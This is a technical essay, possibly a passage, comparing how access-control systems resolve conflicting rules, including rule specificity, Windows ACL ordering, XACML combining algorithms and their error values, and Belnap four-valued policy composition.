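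The program records which packets each rule matches and which it decides. Rule 3 matches everything but decides only the packets that rules 1 and 2 leave over. A later step removes rule 2 as redundant, because rule 3 would accept the same packets. Many firewalls allow only unbroken ranges of numbers, so the last step splits rule 1 into one rule for x from 2 to 3 and another for x from 6 to 7. The finished list has three rules and discards 8 of the 100 possible combinations, the same 8 as the diagram.

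The method guarantees that the list matches the diagram, but a person still has to draw the right diagram. This is much more work for real traffic, because the five usual header fields allow 2¹⁰⁴ different packets. A diagram requires a decision for every case, including those that Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to neglect. An administrator can cover the remaining cases with a branch for "all other values" that leads to discard, but this is default deny again and doesn't prove that anyone has considered the traffic.

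Existing firewalls are a further obstacle. Al-Shaer and colleagues objected that rewriting an existing policy in a high-level language takes far more effort than analysing the rules already in place, and a company with hundreds of old rules could raise the same objection to diagrams. The company would also have to make later changes in the diagram and regenerate the list. If someone edits the list directly during an outage, the next generated version will silently undo the repair.

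## The case for letting the more specific rule win

An ordered list handles exceptions well only if the author puts each one above the rule it qualifies. Under most-specific-takes-precedence, the narrower rule wins wherever it appears, so an exception like rule C, which permits Dana to read "apollo", can go anywhere in the list.

### How a rule reaches people it doesn't name

Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati, in *Access Control*, describe systems in which users, objects and actions can each form a hierarchy. Groups contain smaller groups, and folders contain other folders. A role, a named job such as auditor, can inherit rules from a broader role. An "authorization" is a rule that permits or denies a subject an action on an object. An authorization for a group or folder propagates to everything below that group or folder in the hierarchy. If staff may read the folder "projects", and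 the London office is a group within staff, someone in that office can read a file three folders down, though no rule mentions the office or the file.

Propagation saves administrators a lot of work. Suppose a company wants to give access to everyone in a group of 1,000 users except Bob. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati point out that with only permit rules and default deny, an administrator has to write a rule for each of the other 999 users. If deny rules are also available, two rules are enough, one permitting the group and one denying Bob. These two rules also keep working when people join or leave the group, which *Domains and Policies*, a lecture slide from Imperial College London, gives as a reason for writing policies about groups.

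The two rules conflict over Bob because the group's permission propagates to him. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati consider it natural for the more specific rule to prevail, since deny rules were introduced to handle exceptions like this one. But deny-overrides also keeps Bob out, so his case is no reason to prefer specificity. The two schemes differ when the exception is a permission, as with Dana, or when an exception has its own exception.

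The best argument for specificity is that people already state exceptions this way. Someone who hears "contractors can't read the folder, but Dana can" understands that the exception for Dana takes priority. The notes to a slide from Imperial College London describe the scheme as "possibly more intuitive in many situations". Researchers later tested this guess in an experiment comparing specificity with deny precedence.

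Specificity also lets people add exceptions without changing the general rule. Dana's manager can add one without the consent of whoever wrote the ban, which deny-overrides would require, or the right to edit a shared list, which first match would require. Deleting the exception later brings the general rule back into force for Dana. A conflict-detection tool can skip the conflicts that specificity settles. Lupu and Sloman valued this because they thought preventing groups from overlapping was neither possible nor desirable, and they didn't want administrators to have to rewrite policies that already worked as intended.

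### The Flexible Authorization Framework

Jajodia, Samarati and Subrahmanian, in *A Logical Language for Expressing Authorizations*, objected that the designers of existing access control systems had built each one around a single policy. With Maria Luisa Sapino they developed their alternative into the Flexible Authorization Framework, which they set out in *Flexible Support for Multiple Access Control Policies* (2001). It divides a decision into four stages and lets administrators choose a method for each of the last three:

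1. **Explicit authorizations.** Administrators state who may or may not do what, with a plus sign for a permission and a minus sign for a denial.
2. **Propagation.** The system works out which authorizations reach each user and object through the hierarchies, and which ones others override on the way.
3. **Conflict resolution.** If a permission and a denial both survive, the system can prefer the denial, prefer the permission, prefer neither, or treat the conflict as an error.
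4. **Default decision.** If there is still no answer, the system refuses the request (a closed policy) or allows it (an open policy).

The framework can also enforce constraints on the result, for example that nobody may both submit and approve the same expense claim. Its language limits how rules can refer to one another, so that every set of rules has exactly one outcome.

Specificity operates at the propagation stage, where it removes some authorizations before conflict resolution, but those that remain may still have opposite signs. How many it removes depends on which of two definitions the administrator picks. Suppose group m lies inside group n, and the two have authorizations of opposite sign for the same action and object. Under "most specific overrides", m's authorization replaces n's for every member of m. Under "path overrides", it replaces n's only along paths in the hierarchy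 that pass through m, so n's authorization still applies to any member of m who also belongs to n by another route.

Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati illustrate the difference with a group called Public that contains two departments, Computer Science and Engineering. Public has permission to read a file, and Computer Science has a denial. George belongs to both departments. In the table, Ann and Ben are additions who belong to one department each:

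| Person | Department | No overriding | Most specific overrides | Path overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Computer Science | Permit and deny | Deny | Deny |
| Ben | Engineering | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| George | Both | Permit and deny | Deny | Permit and deny |

Under path overrides, Public's permission reaches George through Engineering, where nothing overrides it. The conflict-resolution stage then determines whether he gets access. If denials take precedence at that stage, he is refused, as he is under most specific overrides.

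If the signs are reversed, so that Public has the denial and Computer Science has the permission, most specific overrides lets George read the file. Under path overrides, both authorizations reach him, so he can't read it if denials win. A person who belonged only to Computer Science could therefore lose access by joining Engineering, a group with no rule of its own. Someone who thinks of Engineering as bound by the general ban might want this result, but an administrator who adds George to Engineering would have to know about rules on two other groups to foresee it.

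### Measuring specificity by distance

Lupu and Sloman group people and machines into domains, which can contain subdomains. A policy for a subdomain takes precedence over a policy for the domain around it. They also consider giving precedence to the policy closest to the object it governs. One can measure this distance by counting the levels from the object up to the domain that the policy names.

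Distance from the user can rank two groups even if neither contains the other. Suppose Dana belongs directly to the Apollo team, and to Contractors through a subgroup called London Contractors. One policy permits the Apollo team to read a file, and another forbids Contractors from reading it. The permission is one level away from Dana and the prohibition is two, so the permission wins and Dana can read the file.

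The drawback is that the answer depends on how somebody drew the hierarchy. If the company dissolves the London subgroup and puts its members directly into Contractors, both distances are one and the policies tie. If it then divides the Apollo team into developers and testers, the permission is two levels away and the prohibition wins. Neither change edits a rule or alters which people each policy covers. Comparing the groups' members avoids this problem, but leaves Dana's case undecided even in the original hierarchy.

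### When neither rule is narrower

A strict definition of specificity must consider both subjects and objects. Suppose two rules govern the same action, one covering subjects S₁ and objects O₁ and the other covering S₂ and O₂. The first rule is more specific if S₁ is a subset of S₂, O₁ is a subset of O₂, and at least one of the two is a proper subset. Under this definition, many conflicting rules can't be ranked because neither is more specific than the other.

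The simplest case where specificity fails is when neither group contains the other. In a university, some citizens work outside the computer science department, and some of the department's members aren't citizens. If one rule permits citizens to read a file and another denies access to the department, neither rule is more specific, so specificity doesn't determine whether a citizen in the department can read the file.

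Rules can also be narrower in different respects. In another example from Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati, one rule permits the computer science faculty to read mail, and another denies the whole department access to personal mail. The permission has the narrower subject, but the denial has the narrower object. A professor could therefore open a personal message if subjects were compared first, but not if objects were. Adding up the distances in the subject and object hierarchies doesn't necessarily resolve the conflict. If the professor is one level below the faculty group and two below the department, and the message is one level below the personal folder and two below the mail folder, the total is three for both rules.

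Any system that uses specificity needs a tie-breaker. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati suggest applying specificity first and letting denials win the conflicts that remain. Systems can also use order. *Polymorphism*, a page on the website of the computing association USENIX, describes a role language in which a role's own rules come before those of its parents, and the order in which the parents are listed settles the remaining conflicts. Other systems can prefer the newer rule, or the rule from the person with more authority, such as a supervisor over an employee.

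Tie-breakers also matter for revocation. If a company tries to cancel Dana's permission for "apollo" by adding a denial for Dana and "apollo", the two rules are equally specific, so the denial works only if denials win ties. According to the notes from Imperial College London, revoking access requires denial precedence, although the system they describe had so far implemented only specificity.

### When a local exception cancels a central ban

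Making exceptions easy to add is a disadvantage when an organisation doesn't want any. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati describe an organisation that wants to keep consultants out of private projects, with no exceptions. If the more specific rule wins, anyone who can give a single consultant access can override the ban, on purpose or by mistake. The client who insisted that no outsider see the Apollo folder would have the same problem. A new ban on contractors also wouldn't override old permissions for individual contractors, so an administrator would have to find and remove those one by one.

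One remedy is to let policy authors mark certain rules as final. The ORION database system divided authorizations into strong and weak. A more specific weak authorization overrides a more general one, but a strong authorization overrides any weak one, however specific. *Supporting Multiple Access Control Policies in Database Systems* (Bertino, Jajodia and Samarati, 1996) likewise distinguishes authorizations that must always be obeyed from those that allow exceptions. In HCL's commercial Domino software, a more explicit policy normally overrides a wider one, but not if an administrator has turned on "Enforce in child settings" for the wider one (HCL Software, *Understanding policy hierarchy and effective policy*).

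This restores the central ban but creates a new kind of conflict. No higher level exists to decide between two strong authorizations of opposite sign, so ORION required strong authorizations to be consistent. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati note that a system can't always enforce this requirement. One strong rule might cover all objects owned by Tom and another all objects created before 2001, and whether they conflict depends on which objects Tom owns at the time. Two levels may also be too few for a company with several layers of management. More levels would require priority numbers, which in their view can make it unclear what a set of authorizations means.

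### File permissions in Windows

Windows gives priority to rules set closer to a file or folder, but it doesn't rank rules for a single user above rules for a group. Every file or folder can have an access control list, made up of entries that each allow or deny a user or group certain kinds of access. An entry is explicit if somebody set it on the object itself and inherited if it came from a folder above. Microsoft's *Order of ACEs in a DACL* gives the standard order: explicit entries, then entries inherited from the parent folder, then those from the grandparent, and so on upwards, with denials before grants at each level. Some AI coding agents similarly give priority to the nearest instruction file.

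Windows then reads the list from the top. As Microsoft's *Security Descriptor* explains, a matching grant gives the user whichever of the requested kinds of access it names. If a matching denial names a requested kind that no earlier entry has granted, Windows stops and refuses the request. Windows allows the request once entries have granted everything requested, and refuses it if no entry matches. Windows therefore applies first match separately to each kind of access, and the sorting of the list makes this behave like a rule that lets the more specific entry win.

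ITPro Today's *Understanding Inherited Permissions* (2005) gives an example with three nested folders. An administrator allows clerks to modify Folder 1, denies them full control of Folder 2 inside it, and allows them to read Folder 3 inside that. A file in Folder 3, memo.doc, has no explicit entries, so its list reads:

| Position | Inherited from | Entry for clerks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Folder 3 | Allow read |
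| 2 | Folder 2 | Deny full control |
| 3 | Folder 1 | Allow modify |

The first entry lets clerks read memo.doc. If a clerk asks to change the file, the first entry doesn't grant that access, the second denies it, and Windows never reaches the third.

Microsoft's *Security Descriptor* also contains a shorter summary of the order: explicit deny, explicit allow, inherited deny, inherited allow. This is correct for a single parent folder. An administrator who applied it to all three folders would put the denial from Folder 2 first and wrongly expect Windows to deny the clerks even read access.

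Whether a personal exception works depends on where the ban is set. If someone denies the marketing group access to a folder and allows Bob, a member of that group, on the same folder, Windows refuses Bob because explicit denials come before explicit grants. If the denial is inherited from the parent folder, an explicit grant lets Bob in. IBM's *Allow or Deny and order of evaluation* describes the same two results for IBM's software. Microsoft's reason for the second result is that a folder's owner, not the owner of the folder above, should decide who can use it. That suits a shared drive on which each team manages its own files. It also means that anyone who controls permissions further down can undo a denial set at the top of the drive.

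Up to Windows NT 4.0, all denials were supposed to come before all grants, according to *Order of ACEs in a DACL*, techshelps' copy of older Microsoft documentation. That order amounts to deny-overrides. Microsoft changed it in Windows 2000, which also began automatically propagating changes in a folder's permissions to the objects below it.

The standard order is still a convention that programs can break. If a program puts a grant above a denial, Windows follows the grant. Microsoft (2007) warns on a developer blog that people can't assume denials take priority unless the entries are in the standard order, and that graphical editors typically don't show the order.

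Explicit entries can also outlast the policy that produced them. When an administrator converted a disk from the older FAT format to NTFS under Windows 2000, every existing folder received an explicit entry that gave everyone full control. Files created later inherited such an entry from the top of the disk. According to Microsoft, if the administrator then removed the entry at the top, the older objects stayed open to everyone because their explicit entries didn't depend on it. The newer files lost their only entry, so nobody could open them.

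## The case for letting the policy's author choose: XACML

AWS, Windows and most firewalls each have one fixed way of resolving conflicts between rules. XACML lets authors choose a combining algorithm for each policy, so a hospital can have prohibitions override permissions in one policy and permissions override prohibitions in another.

### Why the committee offered a menu

OASIS lists a flexible way of combining rules among the basic requirements for a policy language. It argues for this mostly by describing the problem XACML should solve. Large companies enforce their security policies in many systems, such as mail servers and remote-access gateways, and configure each one separately. This makes changing the policy expensive and unreliable, and nobody can get an overall view of the safeguards in force. OASIS wanted one language for all these systems.

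A company's existing systems may resolve conflicts in different ways. If the common language had only deny-overrides, a department that relied on first match would have to rewrite its policy, and might change some decisions by accident. If the language offers several combining algorithms, the department can keep first match and name it in the policy.

### Rules, policies and policy sets

XACML has three levels. A rule has an effect, a condition and a target, which is a simple test that helps the decision point find the rules relevant to a request. A policy has its own target, a list of rules and the name of the algorithm that combines them. A policy set has a target, a list of policies or other policy sets, and the name of the algorithm that combines those. The algorithm of the outermost policy set produces the final decision.

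Nesting lets an author limit a scheme to one part of the rules. Suppose a hospital puts its rules on medical records into one policy and names permit-overrides for it, so that an administrator who is also a patient can read her own record. The hospital puts this policy in a policy set with a second policy that denies all access from outside its network. It names deny-overrides for the set. The administrator can then read her record at work but not at home.

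Version 3.0 offers eight algorithms for new policies. In the table, a "part" is one of the items an algorithm combines, either a rule in a policy or a policy in a policy set. The rows for the four "overrides" algorithms leave out error handling because it changed between versions 2.0 and 3.0.

| Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny if any part denies; otherwise permit if any part permits; otherwise NotApplicable |
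| Permit-overrides | Permit if any part permits; otherwise deny if any part denies; otherwise NotApplicable |
| Ordered-deny-overrides and ordered-permit-overrides | The same decisions, but the decision point must evaluate the parts in the listed order |
| First-applicable | The result of the first part that returns anything other than NotApplicable |
| Only-one-applicable (policies only) | The result of the one policy whose target matches; NotApplicable if no target matches; Indeterminate if several do |
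| Deny-unless-permit | Permit if any part permits; otherwise deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny if any part denies; otherwise permit |

A user asked on the XACML mailing list whether deny-overrides is the logical AND and permit-overrides the logical OR. Anne Anderson answered in *Combining algorithms and "AND" and "OR"* that the algorithms match these operators only if no part returns NotApplicable or Indeterminate.

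The ordered versions matter because of obligations, operations that the enforcement point must carry out along with a decision. Suppose two deny rules apply to a request, one with an obligation to write a log entry and the other with an obligation to alert a guard. Plain deny-overrides may evaluate the rules in any order and stop at the first denial. The decision is deny either way, but whether the guard is alerted can depend on which rule is evaluated first. OASIS recommends an ordered version wherever this uncertainty is unacceptable.

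Only-one-applicable checks the policies' targets before it evaluates any rules, so if two policies' targets match a request, the result is Indeterminate even if both policies would permit it.

None of XACML's standard combining algorithms compares conditions to find the more specific rule. An author who wants Dana's exception to take precedence has to arrange that another way, for example by using first-applicable and putting the exception at the top.

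A menu can include only a small fraction of the possible combining algorithms. Erik Rissanen, the specification's editor, estimated their number in *Making progress?* (Levinson and Rissanen, 2008), an exchange on the committee's mailing list. An algorithm that depends only on which of the four results occur among its parts, and not on their number or order, has 16 possible combinations to handle. It can return any of four results for each, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, such algorithms.

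OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* adds optional algorithms, and XACML also lets users define their own. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control*, object that XACML provides no formal language for defining them. Programmers have to build each new algorithm into every decision point that will use it, which makes wide use impractical. Li and colleagues designed a language, PCL, to fill this gap.

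### One error value with several meanings

Li and colleagues also analysed the algorithms in version 2.0, the standard at the time. They found each algorithm's basic idea easy to understand, but its treatment of errors complicated and sometimes surprising. This was because the single value Indeterminate could mean that a permit rule had failed, that a deny rule had failed, or that only-one-applicable had found several matching policies.

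When deny-overrides combined rules, it treated failed permit rules differently from failed deny rules. A failed permit rule could only have returned permit or NotApplicable, so if another rule permits the request and none denies it, permit is the right result either way. A failed deny rule might have returned deny, so it isn't safe to follow a permit from another rule.

When deny-overrides combined policies, it no longer had this information. A policy that returned Indeterminate didn't pass on which kind of rule had failed, and the algorithm treated every Indeterminate as a denial. The table gives the order of precedence in each case, with P for permit, D for deny, Ind for Indeterminate and NA for NotApplicable:

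| Version 2.0 | Rules, when a permit rule fails | Rules, when a deny rule fails | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | D > P > Ind > NA | D > Ind > P > NA | Ind counts as D |
| Permit-overrides | P > Ind > D > NA | P > D > Ind > NA | P > D > Ind > NA |

The last column isn't symmetrical. Deny-overrides treated a possible denial as a real one, but permit-overrides ranked a definite denial above a possible permission. One would expect permit-overrides to treat a possible permission as a real one, or at least to rank it above a denial.

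This could matter in an emergency. Suppose one hospital policy denies contractors access to a building's evacuation plans, and another permits everyone to read them while the fire alarm is ringing. The hospital combines the two under permit-overrides, with a permit-biased enforcement point that grants access when it receives Indeterminate. If the link to the alarm fails during a fire, the second policy returns Indeterminate, but the first returns deny, which takes precedence. The enforcement point therefore receives deny instead of Indeterminate and refuses the contractor.

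### A refusal when no deny rule applies

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a policy set S that contains two policies, P1 and P2. P1 contains a deny rule, R1, and a permit rule, R2. Both S and P1 use deny-overrides.

To make this concrete, suppose that R1 denies access to people with suspended accounts, R2 permits people who have passed a security course, and P2 permits members of the Apollo team. Dana is on the team and has an active account, but the database of course results is down, and the author has chosen to treat a missing result as an error. Version 2.0 evaluates Dana's request as follows:

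1. R1 returns NotApplicable, because Dana's account isn't suspended.
2. R2 returns Indeterminate, because the decision point can't check the course results.
3. P1 therefore returns Indeterminate.
4. P2 returns permit.
5. S treats the Indeterminate from P1 as a denial and returns deny.

The only deny rule doesn't apply to Dana. P1, the rule that failed, would return permit if Dana has passed the course and NotApplicable if not. P2 permits the request either way, so the answer should be permit even without the missing fact.

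Li and colleagues accept that the right decision here is debatable, but they object that a policy author could reasonably expect a permit and get a denial.

The denial also depends on how the author grouped the rules. If all three were in a single deny-overrides policy, version 2.0 would permit the request, because the algorithm would take into account that the failed rule was a permit rule. In *Making progress?*, Rich Levinson, a committee member from Oracle, argued that this dependence on grouping prevented policy authors from moving rules into separate policies.

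### Two ways to repair it

Daniel Engovatov, a committee member, defended the old design. In comments that Levinson quotes in *Making progress?*, he explained that combining algorithms should handle errors themselves wherever possible, so that errors don't reach the client. This is a fair reason for turning an error into a denial at some point, but it doesn't explain why the algorithm should first discard information that would have led to a better decision.

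In *Combining algorithm combining orders* (2008), Rissanen preferred to let errors pass up from the lower levels, because another policy without an error might still settle the request. Policy authors could place a different algorithm near the top to turn any remaining errors into a definite decision. Rissanen opposed a single setting for the whole decision point, which would have converted errors at every level.

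At that stage he proposed that, under deny-overrides, a policy set should return Indeterminate if any of its policies did and none denied the request. *XACML 3.0 wd 7*, a reader's message about the seventh draft, likewise suggests returning Indeterminate in place of deny. But this would have improved Dana's case only slightly, because S would return Indeterminate and a deny-biased enforcement point would still refuse access.

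The other repair was to record what the failed part could have returned. Rissanen credited this idea to Olav Bandmann, who had found the errors while the two were analysing XACML at the research institute SICS a couple of years earlier. They hadn't proposed it because they expected the committee to find it too controversial. When Levinson had much the same idea in October 2008, Rissanen thought the problem too rare in practice to justify a more complex standard.

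By December, Rissanen and Levinson had agreed on the more precise fix. In *Making progress?* they settled on four algorithms: deny-overrides, permit-overrides, deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny. They rejected two others that would have let a definite permit override a possible denial. Levinson pointed out that someone whom a deny rule would refuse could withhold the fact the rule depended on, turning the denial into an error that a permit would override. The draft of February 2009 added new combining algorithms, and version 3.0 became a standard in January 2013.

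### Three kinds of Indeterminate

Version 3.0 divides Indeterminate into three values. Indeterminate{P} means that the failed part could have returned permit but not deny, Indeterminate{D} that it could have returned deny but not permit, and Indeterminate{DP} that it could have returned either. A permit rule that fails returns Indeterminate{P}, and a deny rule that fails returns Indeterminate{D}.

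OASIS gives deny-overrides seven steps, and the first one that fits determines the result:

| Step | Results among the parts | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any deny | Deny |
| 2 | Any Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate{DP} |
| 3 | Indeterminate{D}, together with permit or Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate{DP} |
| 4 | Any Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{D} |
| 5 | Any permit | Permit |
| 6 | Any Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate{P} |
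| 7 | None of the above | NotApplicable |

The same seven steps now combine both rules and policies. In Dana's case, R1 returns NotApplicable and R2 returns Indeterminate{P}, so P1 returns Indeterminate{P} at step 6. P2 still returns permit. S combines these results and returns permit at step 5.

Step 3 deals with the withheld fact. If a deny rule fails with an error and another rule permits the request, the result is Indeterminate{DP} instead of Permit. This works only if the author has turned on the setting that treats a missing fact as an error. Otherwise the deny rule can return NotApplicable, and the request is permitted.

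Permit-overrides now follows the same steps as deny-overrides, with permit and deny exchanged. In the evacuation example, the policy set returns Indeterminate{DP}, which reaches the enforcement point as a plain Indeterminate, and the contractor gets the plans.

Authors can also split a deny-overrides policy into several deny-overrides policies inside a deny-overrides set without changing any decision, as long as the new policies' targets match every request.

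Levinson (2011) summarised deny-overrides as a chain of precedence: NotApplicable < Indeterminate{P} < permit < Indeterminate{D} < deny. The chain is easier to remember than the seven steps but leaves out Indeterminate{DP}. Combining a permit with an Indeterminate{D} would give Indeterminate{D}, even though the request might have ended in a permit.

The repair makes the decision point do more work when the target of a whole policy fails. In version 2.0 it could return Indeterminate without looking at the policy's rules, but version 3.0 requires it to evaluate them to find out what the policy could have returned. If the rules combine to permit, the policy returns Indeterminate{P}; if they combine to deny, Indeterminate{D}; and if none applies, NotApplicable.

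Levinson at first wanted to avoid this by looking only at the effects written in the rules. A policy with only permit rules can never deny, and software could identify such policies once, in advance. But a policy with both kinds of rules would always count as Indeterminate{DP}, even for a request that only its permit rules cover. He withdrew the objection after concluding that the decision point has to evaluate the rules to pass the full information upwards.

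### What the repair leaves out

First-applicable still uses the old, undivided Indeterminate. If evaluating a permit rule causes an error and the next rule permits the request, the answer would be permit whether or not the failed rule applies. Li and colleagues argued that first-applicable should therefore return permit, but in version 3.0 it still stops at the error and returns Indeterminate.

This can affect the levels above. Stefan wrote to the mailing list that he couldn't find out how deny-overrides should combine an undivided Indeterminate under the revised rules. OASIS specifies that it counts as Indeterminate{DP}. So if the author of P1 switches from deny-overrides to first-applicable, R2's error reaches S as Indeterminate{DP}, and S returns Indeterminate at step 2. Dana loses the permit, although R1 doesn't apply and the order of the two rules makes no difference.

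The seven steps also treat each error separately. Suppose one rule permits staff inside the office, another permits staff outside it, and the system that reports people's locations is down. One of the rules must apply, so the answer should be permit. But both rules return Indeterminate{P}, and so does the policy.

The enforcement point still doesn't receive the kind of error that occurred, because the decision point must return a plain Indeterminate as its final answer. Li and colleagues had criticised this in version 2.0. If two policies under only-one-applicable would both deny a request, the result is Indeterminate, and a permit-biased enforcement point grants the request. An author can prevent this by placing deny-unless-permit at the top, which turns every remaining error into a denial.

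### The cost to a reader

When authors can choose the combining algorithm, a reader has to know which one applies at every level. Deny-overrides makes a prohibition win only within the policy or policy set that names it. Suppose a policy uses deny-overrides to combine rule A, which permits staff to read "projects", with rule B, which forbids contractors to read it. The policy denies a request from Dana, a contractor. But if the surrounding policy set uses permit-overrides and also contains a policy with rule C, which permits Dana to read "projects", the final decision is permit. Someone who read only the inner policy would wrongly conclude that no contractor can read "projects".

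A reader who finds a prohibition that applies in Cedar knows that the request fails, but in XACML the reader also has to check every policy set that contains the prohibition. Later additions can break even a sensible structure. For example, a company that wants both deny-overrides and default deny can place its deny-overrides policy alone inside a deny-unless-permit policy set, which turns everything except a permit into a denial. If somebody then adds a second policy to the outer set, a permit from that policy overrides every denial in the first.

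Names alone may not be enough to identify an algorithm, because version 3.0 also keeps four legacy algorithms for compatibility. An old and a new algorithm can both have the name "deny-overrides", and only the version number in the full identifier tells them apart. OASIS recommends the new ones for new policies but allows authors to mix them. In Dana's case with the failed database, the choice changes the result:

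| Algorithm in P1 | Algorithm in S | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old deny-overrides | Old deny-overrides | Deny |
| New deny-overrides | Old deny-overrides | Deny |
| Old deny-overrides | New deny-overrides | Indeterminate |
| New deny-overrides | New deny-overrides | Permit |

A defender of the menu can reply that departments would differ anyway. Without a common language, their differences would be scattered across the manuals and settings of several products, whereas XACML puts the name of the algorithm in the policy itself. This helps a company whose departments need different schemes. A company that could manage with one scheme gains little from the menu, and would do well to choose one algorithm and require a written reason for using any other.

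### A shorter menu in ACAL

ACAL, OASIS's February 2026 draft successor to XACML, removes some of these differences. It merges policies and policy sets into one kind of policy, which can contain both rules and other policies. It also replaces the separate lists of rule-combining and policy-combining algorithms with one list. ACAL has seven identifiers for combining algorithms, down from 23 in XACML 3.0, a count that includes the legacy ones and the separate versions for rules and policies.

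ACAL keeps the three kinds of Indeterminate and the seven steps of deny-overrides but drops the legacy algorithms, so readers no longer have to work out which deny-overrides a policy uses. Some decisions may change when a company converts old policies, as Dana's does between the first and last rows of the table above. It is safest to look for such changes before the conversion, by testing both versions on requests with missing facts.

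OASIS also removes only-one-applicable, without giving a reason in its list of changes. The algorithm may have fitted badly into the new structure. It compares targets, and an ACAL policy can contain both policies, which have targets, and rules, which no longer do.

Only-one-applicable was the one standard algorithm that reported an overlap between policies as an error. Every algorithm that remains in ACAL resolves a permit and a deny to one or the other, without showing that the policies disagreed. A company that wants to detect such conflicts has to define its own algorithm.

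## The case for keeping a conflict visible: algebras and many-valued logics

Some researchers object to combining algorithms that settle a conflict without reporting it. They regard "permit and deny both apply" as useful information that should be kept until someone with the authority or context to resolve the conflict has seen it. Their languages collect the results and choose between them in separate steps, whereas a combining algorithm usually does both in one.

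### Policies as sets

In *A Modular Approach to Composing Access Control Policies*, Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati objected that existing systems expected a single, complete specification, although restrictions often come from several sources. The algebra in their later paper, *An algebra for composing access control policies* (2002), combines policies that different people may have written independently, even in different languages.

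In this algebra a policy is a set of authorizations, each of which lets one subject perform one action on one object. Authors join policies with set operations. Let A be the authorizations that let staff read "projects", B the same authorizations for contractors, C the ones that let Dana read "apollo", and T those of people who have passed a security course:

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A ∩ T | Staff can read the folder once they have passed the course |
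| A − B | Staff can read the folder, except contractors |
| (A − B) ∪ C | The same, but Dana can read "apollo" |

A fourth operation, closure, adds every authorization that follows from a set of derivation rules, such as a rule that members of a group inherit the group's authorizations. The result can depend on when the policy author applies closure. Suppose A has a single entry for the group "staff", B has a single entry for the group "contractors", and Dana belongs to both groups. If the author closes both sets and then subtracts B from A, the result excludes Dana. If the author subtracts first, A stays the same because the entries differ, and closure then gives Dana access as a member of staff.

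The expression shows which policy is overridden, and three departments can keep maintaining A, B and C separately. But a request is either in the final set or not, so Dana's absence from A − B looks the same as that of a stranger whom nobody authorized.

*Formal Specification and Integration of Distributed Security Policies* (Mejri and Yahyaoui, 2016) represents a policy as a pair of sets, one of accepted requests and one of denied requests. One of the paper's operators combines two policies. It accepts a request if at least one policy accepts it and neither denies it, and denies a request if at least one policy denies it and neither accepts it. If the policies conflict, the result is NotApplicable. Dana's request under A and B would therefore look like one that no rule covers, and default permit would grant it despite the ban on contractors. To keep the conflict visible, a language has to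 let a request be in both sets at once.

### Belnap's four values

This gives four possible results: permit, deny, neither and both. The logician Nuel Belnap published a logic with four such values in 1977, and Bruns, Dantas and Huth applied it to access control in *A Simple and Expressive Semantic Framework for Policy Composition in Access Control* (2007). They wanted to combine policies from different organisations into one. They considered earlier methods ad hoc, with no explanation of whether they offered too many operators or too few.

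Belnap's logic orders its four values in two ways. The information order ranks them by how many effects apply, with neither at the bottom, permit and deny side by side above it, and both at the top. The truth order ranks them by how favourable they are to the request, with deny at the bottom, neither and both side by side in the middle, and permit at the top. Each order supplies two operators, join and meet. The join of two values is the lowest value that ranks at least as high as each of them, and the meet is the highest value that ranks no higher than either.

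| Results to combine | Information join | Information meet | Truth join | Truth meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, deny | Both | Neither | Permit | Deny |
| Permit, neither | Permit | Neither | Permit | Neither |
| Permit, both | Both | Permit | Permit | Both |
| Deny, neither | Deny | Neither | Neither | Deny |
| Deny, both | Both | Deny | Both | Deny |
| Neither, both | Both | Neither | Permit | Deny |

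The information join is the natural way to collect results because it never discards an effect. The truth operators are less intuitive. In the last row, for example, the truth join of a policy with no applicable rule and a policy that contradicts itself is permit.

The last two operators needed here are negation, which swaps permit and deny, and replacement, which changes one chosen value to another and leaves the rest unchanged. Deny-overrides, for example, is the information join followed by replacing "both" with deny.

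When Dana asks to read the file in "apollo", rule A gives permit, rule B deny and rule C permit. Their information join is "both", in whatever order the program takes them. Suppose Apollo's project manager maintains a policy M that permits outsiders whom the client has approved, and the client has approved Dana. The company can replace each "both" with the result of M, and then replace any remaining "neither" with deny:

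| Request | A, B and C joined | After M | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana reads the file | Both | Permit | Permit |
| An unapproved contractor reads it | Both | Neither | Deny |
| An employee reads it | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Dana deletes it | Neither | Neither | Deny |

M affects only the disputed requests. The manager can't use it to open the folder to people whom no other rule permits, or to shut out employees whose access is undisputed. If the company had combined A, B and C with deny-overrides first, the result for a disputed request would have been a plain deny, and M could not have distinguished it from an undisputed one.

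Bruns and colleagues call this decoupling conflict resolution from composition. In *Access-Control Policies via Belnap Logic*, Bruns and Huth intend it for large policies with many authors, where the person who combines the parts may not know why each rule is there. Tsankov and co-authors (2014) added Belnap's values to the logic programming language Datalog because existing formal languages could express delegation of authority or composition of policies, but not both.

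The four values can also be used to mark overlaps between policies that agree. XACML's only-one-applicable algorithm, which OASIS dropped from ACAL, reported such overlaps too. *The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011) reproduces a formula for this. The information join of a policy with its own negation is "both" if the policy applies and "neither" if it doesn't. The information meet of these joins for two policies is therefore "both" only when both policies apply. Joining that meet to the ordinary combined result marks every overlap as "both".

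### Consensus, errors and votes

PCL, Li and colleagues' language for writing combining algorithms, also has a value for conflict, alongside permit, deny and NotApplicable. They use this value to define two algorithms that XACML lacks. Weak consensus returns permit if some policies permit and none denies, deny if some deny and none permits, and conflict if some permit and others deny. Strong consensus requires every policy to return the same result, so even a permit and a NotApplicable make a conflict. It would suit a dataset that two companies own jointly, where one company's failure to consider a request shouldn't count as agreement.

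An author defines an algorithm in PCL by filling in a four-by-four table that gives the result for every pair of inputs. For a longer list, the program combines the first two results, combines the outcome with the third, and so on. This makes the algorithm a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its inputs one at a time, and its state is the result so far. For Dana under weak consensus, the machine is in the permit state after rule A, moves to conflict after rule B, and stays there after rule C.

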